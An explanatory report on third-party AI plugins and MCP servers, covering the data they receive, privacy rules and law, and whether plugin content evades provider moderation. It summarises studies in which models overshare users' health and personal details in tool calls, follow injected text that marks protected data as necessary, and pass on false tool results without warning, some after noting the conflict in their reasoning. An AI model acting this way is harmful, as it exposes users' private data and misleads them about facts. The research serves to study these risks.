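# Third-party AI plugins: the data they receive, the content they return, and whether they can get round a model provider's safety systems

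## What is an AI plugin, and what passes between it, the model and the user?

An AI plugin is an add-on that lets an AI assistant use an outside service, such as a calendar, a shop or a company's document store. The assistant runs on a model provider's platform, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The service usually runs on a computer that the plugin's developer controls (the plugin server). When a user asks for something that needs the service, the model sends a request to the plugin server and reads the response. This exchange sends part of the user's data outside the platform and brings in text that the provider did not write. It is an open question how well the provider's protections around its model work when a third party supplies some of what the model reads and the user sees.

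Companies have sold plugins as apps, connectors, actions and extensions, and "plugin" here covers all of these. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* uses the word more narrowly, for an outer package. The part inside that connects to a service such as Slack is called an "app", and the package can also hold skills, which are written instructions for carrying out a task. Anthropic's plugins similarly contain connectors, skills or both, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic centraliza la publicación de plugins para Claude en un nuevo portal* (2026). A package that contains only skills may have no plugin server, but the model still receives its text.

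Most plugins now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A server that follows the standard publishes a list of tools. Each tool is one action, such as "search notes" or "send email", and comes with a name, a description and a set of input fields. Any platform that supports MCP can read the list and call the tools, so a developer can write one server and connect it to several assistants. The standard also covers how users sign in, and an extension, MCP Apps, covers interfaces that a plugin displays on the screen. These rules govern the format of the messages, so a server can follow them and still describe its tools falsely.

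### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user wants to book a restaurant table and has connected a plugin with two tools, one that finds free tables and one that books them. If the service needs an account, the user signs in on the service's own page, and the platform receives an access token, a string of characters that stands in for the password. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written for business customers, says that ChatGPT never receives the password and that the token stays out of the text the model reads. An attacker who manipulates the model should therefore find no credentials in that text to steal.

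The platform fetches the tool list and places it in the model's context, the text the model has available when it writes. The booking tool's description might cover what it does (reserve a table) and what it needs (a restaurant, a date, a time, a party size and a name). OpenAI's developer documentation, *Plugins*, requires developers to label whether each tool only reads data, whether it can destroy anything, and whether it interacts with outside systems or accounts. The platform can later use these labels to decide when to ask the user for permission.

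When the user asks for a table for four on Friday at eight, the model compares the request with the descriptions in its context and picks the search tool. A user can also name a plugin directly, but ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant, so the choice depends heavily on the developer's wording. OpenAI's rules forbid descriptions that push the model to prefer one plugin over another.

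After choosing the tool, the model fills in the request's fields: Friday's date, eight o'clock, four people. The platform adds other data, including the access token. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, since January 2026 ChatGPT has also included an anonymised conversation identifier, which lets a developer link several requests from the same chat.

The plugin server runs its code and returns a response, such as a list of three restaurants with free tables. The model reads the response and lists the restaurants for the user. Once the user picks one, the model writes a second request, this time to the booking tool. That request would change something outside the conversation, so the platform may first prompt the user to confirm it. The server then makes the booking and returns a reference number, and the model writes a message telling the user that the table is booked.

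That last sentence is reliable only if the server's response is, because the model cannot check the restaurant's diary itself. OpenAI similarly warns users of the Coinbase plugin, where more is at stake, that a reply in the chat does not by itself confirm that a trade went through.

### The four streams

Four streams of content pass between the parties in a call like this one.

| Stream | Who writes it | Who reads it | What the user sees |
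|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and instructions | The plugin's developer | The model | The directory listing, but seldom the full text |
| Requests | The model, with additions from the platform | The plugin server | Sometimes the contents, in a confirmation prompt |
| Responses | The plugin server | The model, and the plugin's interface if it has one | Usually the model's account of them |
| Interface | The plugin's developer | The user | Everything on the screen, but not the messages behind it |

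Descriptions and instructions have grown well beyond a line of text per tool. Since May 2026 ChatGPT has also read general instructions that a server sends when the connection opens, such as how to use its tools together. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (24 November 2026) describes a beta feature that lets a server publish whole skills alongside its tools. Claude loads a skill when a task calls for it, and the skill updates with the server, so the user has nothing to install. This makes it convenient for a developer to correct a mistake, but it also lets the developer change a fairly long set of instructions to the model without the user doing anything.

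The model writes the content of each request, but the developer decides which fields it contains. A booking tool that asks for "any relevant background" as well as a date and party size may receive much more than those two details, and OpenAI tells developers not to include such catch-all fields. OpenAI states that a plugin has no general access to a user's stored memories and receives only what each request contains, although memory can influence how the model words the request. According to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*, Anthropic plans a file-upload feature that will send documents to a server without passing their contents through the model's context, so the request would carry material that the model had not read.

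A response can contain plain text, structured data (the restaurant names and times as separate fields), and metadata for the plugin's interface. The user normally sees the model's summary rather than the response itself. The model can also use information from one response in its next request, as it did with the chosen restaurant above. In business workspaces, OpenAI's compliance logs record requests and responses, and administrators can export them.

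The interface is the hardest stream to follow. A plugin can draw a widget inside the conversation, such as a map or a seating plan, and the widget can pass information to the model. OpenAI's whitepaper uses the term "whisper" for one kind of message that goes from the widget to the model without appearing as a turn in the chat. If the user clicks on a table by the window, a whisper can pass that choice to the model so that the user doesn't have to type it. OpenAI treats whispers as untrusted input and states that they cannot trigger actions. But its developer documentation also describes a separate way for a widget to call the plugin's tools directly when the user presses a button, so a request does not always start with the model.

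Claude now has a related feature, elicitation, which lets the server pause a call to request confirmation or information from the user. According to Diario TI, Anthropic presents it as suitable for actions that spend money or delete data. The plugin server sends the request, so elicitation differs from a confirmation prompt that the provider imposes on the plugin.

### The part the provider cannot see

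All four streams cross the platform or appear on it, and the provider can in principle inspect them. It cannot inspect the code on the plugin server in the same way. OpenAI states in the whitepaper that these servers operate outside its environment and that it does not control what developers store or for how long. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a help page on an older kind of plugin, states that the company does not audit or control how outside services use the data they receive.

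In the restaurant example, the provider could record that a booking request for four people went out and a reference number came back. It could not tell from this whether the server had also copied the user's name to a marketing list, or whether a programmer had rewritten the booking code the night before. Most such rewrites are ordinary maintenance, but a hostile one would look the same to the provider as long as requests and replies kept their usual form.

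There are some partial exceptions. A developer can host a plugin on ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI's own hosting service, but a Site can itself connect to an external server. A company can also run a plugin server inside its own network and read all the code, though OpenAI still can't.

### The provider's safety systems

"Safety systems" means the provider's protections taken together. Those in OpenAI's whitepaper fall into five groups:

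- Trained behaviour: OpenAI trains its models to put trusted instructions above text that turns up in documents, partly as a defence against prompt injection (text in material the model reads that makes it follow someone other than the user or the provider).
- Moderation: automatic classifiers look for content that breaks the provider's rules, and OpenAI applies them to tool calls both as they happen and afterwards.
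- Confirmation prompts: the platform asks the user before an action goes ahead, above all when the action would change data in another system.
- Limits on network access: widgets run in a sandbox that by default can reach only the addresses the plugin has declared, and OpenAI blocks domains that it knows to be malicious.
- Account enforcement: OpenAI can switch a plugin off at once, remove it from the directory and notify the administrators of affected workspaces.

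OpenAI writes in one part of its whitepaper that changes made through custom plugins, which a user or organisation connects without OpenAI's review, should always need explicit confirmation. Elsewhere it describes a setting under which ChatGPT asks only before important or sensitive actions. Personal users have had a similar choice since June 2026. The protection that confirmation gives therefore depends on the setting and on whether the platform correctly recognises an action as important.

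Administrators can add their own rules, for instance that an email tool may send messages only to addresses within the company. The platform checks each request against these rules before sending it. Like the five groups above, the rules apply on the platform's side of the connection and do not control what happens inside the plugin server.

### From ChatGPT plugins to apps and back

OpenAI launched the first ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. *Number of ChatGPT Plugins (2023)*, a tally on the site whatplugin.ai, lists eleven services at launch, including the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, and 943 plugins by 29 August. But the technology publication Every later recalled that adoption was poor. In November 2023 OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a particular purpose. Their builders could add "actions", which connect a GPT to an outside service. According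 to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026), users could not start new conversations with the original plugins after 19 March 2024, and the shutdown was complete on 9 April.

MCP followed in November 2024 and gave the industry a common format. OpenAI used it for its next attempt, "apps", which it announced on 6 October 2025 in *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025), along with a kit for building them. The launch partners included Booking.com, Canva, Spotify and Zillow, and The Decoder reported that OpenTable would follow, two and a half years after its first ChatGPT plugin. On 17 December OpenAI opened a public directory and began accepting submissions from outside developers, as it announced in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Around the same time it renamed its existing "connectors" as apps, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT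 App Directory and Opens Apps SDK in Preview*.

The word "plugin" came back in 2026, when OpenAI announced on 26 March that plugins had arrived in Codex, its coding product (Neowin, 2026). In July OpenAI merged these with ChatGPT apps and renamed the app directory the Plugin Directory. Alpic, a company that works with MCP developers, described the change the day after the release. OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs and helping their creators move to plugins. The standard retirement date in affected Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026.

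Current directory sizes are only roughly comparable. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 connectors for Claude in late November 2026, according to Diario TI. Two months earlier, the Claude Marketplace had opened with over 2,000 plugins and interfaces to business software, according to etailment's *Anthropic startet Claude Marketplace mit über 2.000 Plug-ins* (2026). The two numbers probably count different things, so they are not good evidence of fivefold growth. Anthropic also reports over 700 million downloads a month of the software kits for MCP, but one developer's automated systems can download the same kit many times, so this figure is a poor guide to how many plugins exist.

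OpenAI's help page gives no total for ChatGPT, though eligible workspace administrators can export the public catalogue as a spreadsheet. The potential audience was 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

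## What user data do plugins receive, and what happens to it afterwards?

The plugin's developer defines the fields of a request, but the model fills them in. The amount of personal data a plugin receives therefore depends a good deal on what the model selects as necessary for the task.

### How the model fills in a request

According to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), the model receives a tool's description and input fields but not its code. If a weather plugin has a field called "location", the model has to guess whether the code needs a street address or only a city.

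The model can fill the field with anything in its context. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) list user profiles, earlier messages, retrieved documents and the results of previous tool calls as the usual sources. They point out that ordinary tool permissions control only whether the model may call a tool, not which of these details it may send to which company.

In an example from *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The model sends the weather service the hospital's full name and street address, although a city and a date would have been enough. The service's operator can guess from this that the user has cancer. No attack is involved, and the forecast is correct. Li and Xu's explanation is that models aim to complete the task, and extra detail rarely interferes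 with that.

Most of this surplus is in free-text fields, such as notes, search queries and messages, which can hold anything, unlike a date field. When a user wanted a couples-counselling session in the calendar, all three models that Li and Xu tested put the session's purpose and the therapist's name in the event title. In an email to a manager about a day off, all three mentioned the user's anxiety and panic attacks.

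These examples come from a test of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 on 20 everyday requests. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained at least one personal detail that the researchers considered unnecessary. An explicit instruction to protect privacy reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. The test is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that contained personal details, and all three models date from 2024. Which details are unnecessary is also debatable, since someone may well want their therapist's name in their own calendar.

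*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a larger test with 2,150 cases, checks whether each detail fits the purpose of the tool that receives it. By that standard, a delivery service is allowed to receive the user's postal address but a product-support service is not (the example is from Dong and colleagues).

Dong and colleagues also tested whether a written privacy policy in the model's instructions is enough to hold the model to such limits. They gave five DeepSeek and Claude configurations an invented customer's age, gender, income and occupation, and added text that presented these details as necessary for the task (a form of prompt injection). With no restriction, the models put protected details into the request in 20 of 30 sessions. Under the strictest policy they still did so in 8 of 30, all with Claude models. The sample is small and the scenario artificial, but the results suggest that the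 same instruction can protect data well with one model and badly with another.

### What a developer can infer from a request

A request can reveal a lot even when every word in it is necessary. *SPILLage* (2026), a study of AI agents shopping on the web, records a query for "halal certified lactose-free nut-free protein powder" and treats it as oversharing. The shop may need all of these words to find the right product, but anyone who reads them can also infer the buyer's likely religion, an intolerance and an allergy.

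In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately a model can infer users' personal attributes from tool calls. They invented 1,000 people with 17 attributes each and had a model carry out travel, health, shopping and career tasks for each person, using real tools from 25 MCP servers. A second model then guessed the attributes from the tool calls, without seeing the conversations. Its guesses were right 17.97% of the time with no tool calls, 24.24% with the calls that reached a single server, and 32.77% with the calls from all four of a person's tasks.

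The gain from a single server's view is fairly modest, and the last two figures are only roughly comparable because they cover different sets of cases. But the average includes four exact identifiers, such as name and phone number, which the model got right only 35 times out of 16,000. It did much better on broader attributes when it could see a whole task, with 58% correct for citizenship and 50% for religion, though some of these correct answers would have come from guessing common ones.

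Most of the information came from what the model sent. Guesses based on the contents of requests, without the responses, were right 27.71% of the time, while using only tool names and the order of calls gave worse results than plain guessing. So a developer's choice of input fields matters more here than the fact that someone used the plugin.

The people in this test were synthetic, and a model wrote their tasks from their full profiles, so the tasks may contain more or fewer personal clues than real requests do. The test probably understates the risk in one respect, because many plugins require an account. The developer of such a plugin already knows the user's name and email address, so they can attach any inference to a real person and combine requests from different conversations.

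### What developers have asked for

The broadest count of what plugins collect comes from May 2024 and is now out of date. For *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) downloaded 119,274 custom GPTs and the specifications of the 4,592 plugins (actions) inside them. They used a language model to sort the description of each input field into a list of 145 data types, with about 92% accuracy. They did not record traffic, so their results show what data developers asked for, not what users sent.

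About half of the plugins asked for five or more types of data, and a fifth asked for ten or more. The most common type was search queries, meaning the user's input in raw or processed form, which 46.5% of the custom GPTs with plugins passed on. Asking for some of the data broke OpenAI's rules at the time. In 9.1% of these GPTs, a plugin asked for security credentials. Most of those were API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service. Only 0.7% of the GPTs had a plugin that asked for passwords.

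Users may not notice that a custom GPT is sending their data to a second plugin. In one custom GPT for healthy recipes, the main plugin received the ingredients and dietary preferences it needed to find a recipe, while an advertising plugin received the user's entire message, including health details. Another advertising plugin, AdIntelli, collected keywords about the conversation and was present in 3.5% of the custom GPTs that had plugins. Wu and colleagues concluded that AdIntelli could have tracked users across GPTs, but they did not observe it doing so.

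Users could not have learned much of this from the privacy policies, which left out most data types. Only 5.8% of the plugins disclosed everything they collected. Among the policy texts that several plugins shared, 27% were empty and 3.8% consisted of a tracking pixel, a tiny image that records who opens a page. The automated comparison tended to report too many mismatches, and a manual check found that about 13% of those it reported were wrong. Nearly half of the plugins disclosed more than half of the data they collected, so the policies that failed were typically incomplete rather than entirely false.

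An earlier study, *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Wan and colleagues, 2024), found similar gaps when it examined all 1,038 original ChatGPT plugins between November 2023 and April 2024. The link to the legal documents did not work for 271 plugins, and for another 118 it led to something else, such as a company's home page. More than a third of the plugins therefore gave users no readable terms or privacy policy.

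Advertising has continued in the MCP era, although it seems rare. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) found signs of it on 579 of 101,363 open MCP servers (0.57%) in November 2026. They then sent varied queries to 171 tools that returned ads. Repeating a query produced almost the same ads, but changing its topic, or changing it from a neutral question to one about buying, usually produced different ones. At least some operators therefore earn money from the content of requests.

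This does not show that they build profiles of users. Many of the ads were ordinary search results with a commission link attached, and a search for shoes will return different links from a search for hotels. The researchers also opened a new session for each call and could not test the 159,724 servers that require a login, where a developer could most easily build a profile.

### How well the receiving end protects the data

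Developers who don't intend to misuse data can still expose it. Yan and colleagues found that 368 of the 1,038 original ChatGPT plugins exposed a configuration file, parts of which were meant only for OpenAI. When they sent requests from outside ChatGPT to the addresses in these files, 173 plugins returned valid data. The developers of those plugins had failed to restrict access, but the test did not measure how many plugins exposed personal information, because valid data could be as harmless as a weather report. OpenAI's security team acknowledged the findings but said the problems were outside its scope. By the plugin store's last day, in April 2024, about a quarter of the exposed files had become inaccessible.

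Newer servers have comparable weaknesses. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 and ran security tests on 414. After checking the results by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers. One document-search server passed users' search text straight to its database, so an outsider could have retrieved records that the search should not return. The developer has since fixed it. The automated tests also flagged 18 servers for revealing access tokens or similar secrets.

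Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, the standard sign-in method by which a service issues access tokens, though some of these servers used API keys or fixed tokens instead. 106 of 464 servers let anybody use their tools without credentials in the one scan that recorded this. The sample probably leans towards weak servers, because Padilla did not try to log in anywhere and servers that turned away anonymous visitors tended to drop out.

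Many of the servers may have been experiments, since 193 of those 464 had disappeared three days later. The study is therefore weak evidence about a large company's plugin in an official directory. It is more relevant to custom plugins, for which a user or an employer may have only a web address to judge by.

Ordinary engineering habits can also spread data within a service. A programmer may log requests to find out why they fail, which puts the name of the cancer hospital in a file that the privacy policy may not mention. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) analysed 10,655 MCP servers and found 1,317 (12.4%) in which private data could pass through the program into a log, an outside connection or a visible output. The count covers possible routes, whether or not any data had leaked through them.

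### When a plugin passes data to another AI service

Many software companies have added AI features to their products, and some now offer these features as plugin tools. A Claude user who asks a plugin to summarise a document may unknowingly send it to a second model at another company. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* (2026) reports that 189 of 487 Claude plugins (39%) appear to work this way.

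PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of such risks to businesses, reviewed all 7,517 tools of the plugins then in Claude's directory and rated how likely each tool was to use another AI service. It reports no traffic measurements and does not explain the basis for its ratings, so its figure for plugins is an estimate. The figure also depends on counting plugins rather than tools. PromptArmor flagged only 386 tools, about 5% of the total, but counted every plugin that had at least one flagged tool. Zoom's plugin, for instance, was counted because of one of its five tools, which searches meeting recordings and transcripts.

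The guess behind the ratings is plausible for many of these tools. The largest groups generate images and other content, search by meaning, or summarise and answer questions, and companies commonly use AI models for all of these. But a company may run the model on its own computers, and then no other company receives the data. Anthropic's November count of connectors was far higher than 487, so the proportion may be different now.

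If a plugin passes the user's data to an outside AI service, that service's data practices apply in addition to those of the platform and the plugin's developer. The service may keep the data for a different period, process it in another country or use it for training. According to PromptArmor, Zoom can draw on twelve outside AI suppliers and ten families of models. A developer can also replace one model with another without changing anything that the platform can see. Developers usually do this for ordinary reasons of cost or quality, but a company that approved the plugin based on its old supplier would have no way of noticing the change.

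### What the platforms' rules allow

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) set the main limit on what developers may do with a request once they receive it. They may collect, use and store requests only as needed to answer them or comply with the law. They must keep the data reasonably secure and tell OpenAI promptly about any breach. If they process personal data, they must first show the user a privacy notice, and they may collect only what the purposes stated in the notice reasonably require.

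OpenAI's plugin guidelines tell developers to avoid catch-all fields. A tool may include a short field for the user's intention only if this clearly improves the result, and it may not request the whole conversation. A plugin server also may not reconstruct the chat log from the requests it receives, for example by using the conversation identifier to link them. When a plugin needs the user's location, it should get an approximate one from the platform instead of asking the model for an address.

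The guidelines ban four kinds of data outright: payment card data, protected health information, government identification numbers, and credentials such as passwords. OpenAI's terms define protected health information as HIPAA does. This US law mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, so a hospital's name in a request to a weather service would normally fall outside the ban. The name could still count as sensitive personal data, which a plugin may collect only if its function strictly requires it and the user has consented.

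The guidelines forbid advertisements but permit behavioural profiling if the developer discloses it, keeps it narrow and gives users real control over it. This is hard to reconcile with the stricter sentence in the terms, which allows requests to be used only to produce an answer. The required privacy policy must list the purposes of collection, the categories of recipients and the retention period. A developer could meet the requirement on recipients with a phrase such as "AI service providers", without naming any, and the guidelines set no maximum retention period.

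The 2025 version of Anthropic's directory policy similarly told developers to take from the user's context only the data their server needed to function, and not to collect other parts of the conversation, even for logging.

These rules give a provider grounds to remove a plugin, but some violations are much easier to find than others. OpenAI reserves the right to review plugins but says it has no obligation to monitor them. A reviewer can spot an overly broad input field in the tool list, but can't tell from it how long the developer keeps the requests it receives.

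The terms also let OpenAI use a plugin's responses under its agreement with the user, which can include using them to improve its services. OpenAI may continue to use old responses after the developer has withdrawn the plugin. A user who connects a document store therefore needs to consider the platform's data settings as well as the developer's policy.

### Deletion and data protection law

Suppose the user with the hospital appointment later deletes the chat. The provider removes its own copy, subject to its retention rules, but the weather service still has the request. Wu and colleagues noted that, with custom GPTs, OpenAI's deletion controls may not cover data on developers' servers. Further copies may remain in backups and logs, or with an AI service the plugin used. Disconnecting the plugin stops new requests but doesn't erase old ones, and any email it has already sent stays in the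 recipient's inbox.

The user has to ask the developer to delete the rest. This is difficult because ChatGPT can call an installed plugin without the user naming it, and few people will remember which services received what data. If the plugin has no accounts, the developer may also be unable to tell which plugin requests came from that user.

Under the GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, a developer's duties depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions. OpenAI's terms treat the platform and the developer as independent, with neither processing data on behalf of the other. A developer that acts as a controller needs its own legal basis for using the data. It must inform users, collect no more than necessary and respond when they ask to see or delete their data. Using information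 that reveals someone's health or religion requires explicit consent or another specific exception.

The platform has the same duties for its own copy, and it must tell users who receives their data. The GDPR also requires a controller that erases data at a person's request to notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. On its face, this could oblige a platform to pass some deletion requests on to plugin developers. It is less clear whether pressing "delete" on a chat counts as a legal request for erasure.

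A contract can't settle these roles by itself, because courts look at who made the decisions. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Fashion ID, a clothing retailer that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A platform whose model writes the request and sends it to a plugin is in a partly similar position, although users choose their plugins, whereas Fashion ID's visitors had no say over the button.

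California's privacy law gives residents a right to opt out of the sale of their personal data. Wu and colleagues looked for such opt-out controls in custom GPTs and found none.

A company that connects a plugin to its customer records is normally a controller of those records, and the agreement between OpenAI and the developer does not cover the company's responsibilities. If the developer handles the records on the company's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract between them, and the developer needs the company's authorisation before it uses another processor. An AI service behind a summarising tool would usually count as another processor.

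## Can content from a plugin reach the user without passing the provider's moderation?

A plugin can return a wrong price, an abusive customer review or a picture that breaks the provider's rules. The user may see this material in the model's words or in the plugin's own interface, and sometimes a second AI model has produced it. Moderation can catch some of it, but even a perfect filter for banned content would let the wrong price through, because a wrong price isn't banned content.

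This can happen without the plugin giving the model instructions, which is the separate problem of prompt injection. It can also happen without a hostile developer. If a restaurant forgets to update its booking diary, the user gets the same wrong answer about free tables as if the restaurant had lied.

### OpenAI's 2023 rule on circumvention

In 2023 OpenAI told developers not to use plugins "to circumvent or interfere with" its safety systems. The wording still appears in the usage policies of another company, Playbook, which copied OpenAI's section on plugins and substituted its own name. The substitution seems to have been mechanical, because "Playbook" also replaced "OpenAPI", a format for describing web services, in the neighbouring rule against "irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms". The rest of that rule matches the version of OpenAI's policy that developers quoted in the forum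 thread *Plug-in Policies (irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions)*.

Other restrictions supported the rule. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reports that plugins had to follow OpenAI's content policy and could not use image-generating models other than OpenAI's own. OpenAI also advised developers to return raw data and let ChatGPT write the answer. Users did not deal with plugins directly except for a few steps such as signing in, so nearly everything they saw had gone through OpenAI's model.

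Bad content could still reach users under this arrangement. Iqbal and colleagues examined about 270 plugins in June and July 2023 and found 37 that could manipulate users through deceptive design, inappropriate recommendations or false information. The count includes plugins capable of manipulation, whether or not they had manipulated anyone. The researchers also doubted that OpenAI fully enforced its restrictions. OpenAI replied that the reported issues posed no security risk to the platform.

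OpenAI's later usage policies contain a general rule against circumventing safeguards, with exceptions for work that OpenAI supports and for research under its publication policy. A newer plugin guideline adds that tool descriptions and other metadata may not override the platform's safeguards. OpenAI's developer terms forbid plugins from interacting with users in a deceptive, false or misleading way, and allow OpenAI to refuse to display any response that breaks the rules.

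### What OpenAI says its safety systems cover

The table sorts OpenAI's public statements, most of them from its June 2026 whitepaper, by safety system and by stream. "Covered" means that OpenAI says the system applies to the stream, but doesn't indicate how well the system works. Other providers may arrange their protections differently.

| Safety system | Descriptions and instructions | Requests | Responses | Interface |
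|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Not stated | Not stated | Partly: hidden instructions, but no mention of false or harmful content | Partly: messages from the widget to the model count as untrusted |
| Moderation | Covered: "policy screening of MCP prompts" | Covered | Partly: monitoring for "malicious content" from custom plugins | Partly: messages from the widget to the model, but no mention of the display |
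| Confirmation prompts | Not stated | Covered, depending on settings | Not stated | Partly: actions, but not the display |
| Limits on network access | Not stated | Covered | Partly: links to untrusted sites | Covered: the widget can reach only approved addresses |
| Account enforcement | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered: OpenAI can switch the widget off |

OpenAI does not explicitly exclude any stream of content from a safety system. It says it does not vet or certify custom plugins, so protection for users of those plugins has to work while the plugin is in use.

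Two of the entries for moderation are hard to interpret because OpenAI's whitepaper doesn't define "prompt" or "malicious content". In MCP, a "prompt" is a ready-made template that a server can offer to users, but the word could also refer loosely to any text a server supplies, including tool descriptions. "Malicious content" certainly suggests attacks on the model or the user's computer, but it might not include an abusive restaurant review.

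Some of OpenAI's moderation of tool calls happens only after the call. That moderation can lead OpenAI to remove a plugin and so protect later users, but the first user has already read the response.

### When the model repeats or summarises a response

When the model uses a plugin's response to write its answer, the provider has two chances to stop harmful content, because it can check both the response and the answer. False content is harder to stop because the model would have to notice that it is false, and it often has nothing to compare the response with.

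Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024) provided the early evidence in *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*. They connected GPT-3.5-turbo and an early version of Gemini to a weather service, Wikipedia and a news service, and altered the data before the models read it. They deleted key details, replaced them with false ones, or inserted misleading ones. The table gives the share of attempts in which the change affected the answer as intended, with GPT-3.5-turbo first and Gemini second.

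| Source and altered details | Deleted | Inserted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service: place and temperature | 88% / 90% | 64% / 79% | 93% / 90% |
| Wikipedia: dates | 71% / 56% | 30% / 34% | 74% / 64% |
| News service: people, organisations and places | 92% / 81% | 12% / 8% | 84% / 70% |

The high rates for deletion are not very surprising, since a model can't report a temperature it never received. Replacement is more worrying because the user gets a complete, plausible answer. Insertion worked less well, and Zhao and colleagues noted that changes that made no sense tended to fail. Both models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest.

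Newer models have the same basic weakness. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of them with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that did calculations. They replaced the correct result with a plausible false one, such as the name of a former German chancellor instead of the current one. The models passed on the false content in 68.0% of cases with the search tool, 40.1% with the summaries and 35.5% with the calculations.

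People give models tools to supply information that the models lack, so a high rate is not in itself a fault. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that each model answered correctly without a tool. With the search tool, the models switched to the false answer in 56.4% of these cases. In a smaller test, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did so less often, in 33.3% to 40.0% of such cases.

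The models repeated absurd search results less often than plausible ones. When the results named "11" as the German chancellor, or gave a similarly unrelated answer to another question, the models repeated it in 12.6% of cases. Moderation would be little help with either kind of error, because text such as the name of a former chancellor is harmless.

False content from a plugin is probably harder for a model to detect than a false answer to a general knowledge question. The models accepted false answers more often about facts that change quickly, and many plugins supply such facts, such as prices, table availability and order status. A model that knows which animal was first in orbit has some basis for doubting a false search result about it, but it has no similar knowledge to check a plugin's claim that a particular restaurant is full on Friday.

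The models also rarely warned the user. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content came with a warning, and the figure fell to 1.5% when Muse Glimmer, which gave a large share of the warnings, was excluded. Models sometimes gave no warning even when they had detected a problem. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the calculation runs in which they then gave the false result, and in most of those runs they also mentioned the correct number.

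Telling models to be careful helped a little. In six of the models, telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced acceptance of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced the rate to 67.6%, but also made them somewhat less accurate when the search results were correct.

A plugin that returns false data can be worse than no plugin. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that receive correct tool results, misleading results, or no task evidence. Agents did worse with persistently misleading results than with no evidence, including agents whose search tool was otherwise better.

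Training and filters are meant to catch harmful content, but one test suggests that models often don't apply their training to text they are asked to process. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), models carried out harmless tasks on harmful material that the user had supplied. When the researchers told them to check the material's safety first, the rate of harmful responses fell from a much higher level to below 5% for several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. The models could evidently recognise the material but did not look for it unprompted. This is only indirect evidence about plugin responses, because the models are older and the text came from a user rather than a plugin.

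A plugin's response can also lead the model to a harmful answer without being harmful itself. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight fairly small open models harmful requests along with real web pages on the same subject. Even pages that warned against the behaviour increased harmful compliance, by 25% on average compared with no page. According to the paper, the harmful details came from the model, not the page. The effect was larger when the model fetched the page with a tool while answering (an average of 2.66 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5) than when the same text was already in its prompt (2.47).

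So a filter could examine a plugin's response, correctly find nothing wrong with it, and still miss the problem. A check on the model's final answer is better placed to catch it, but Nawal and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests stayed elevated even with filters on both the input and the output. Their test concerns users who ask for something harmful, so it does not show that plugins expose people with innocent questions to dangerous answers.

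### When the plugin draws its own interface

In 2023, a plugin's content almost always passed through the model before reaching the user. Today a plugin can display its own widget in the conversation, and the model may never process what the widget shows.

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, ChatGPT loads the interface in an iframe, a separate web page embedded in the conversation, and the developer's code arranges the data from the response on the screen. That code can also keep some information in a field for content that the model should not see, usually because the model doesn't need it. For example, the model doesn't need to know which filter or panel the user has open.

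Suppose the restaurant plugin shows a map with photographs and customer reviews. The model might receive only three names and the free times, while the reviews go to the widget. If a review is abusive, the model can't leave it out, and its training makes no difference because it didn't write or choose the text.

Whether the provider can moderate a plugin's content depends on how that content reaches the user. If a restaurant plugin includes reviews in its response, they pass through the platform, where OpenAI could check them. But a widget can also load images and other files from addresses that the developer has declared, and those files can go straight from the developer's server to the user's screen. A restaurant can replace the photograph at an approved address when its menu changes, and a hostile developer could do the same with a picture that breaks the rules.

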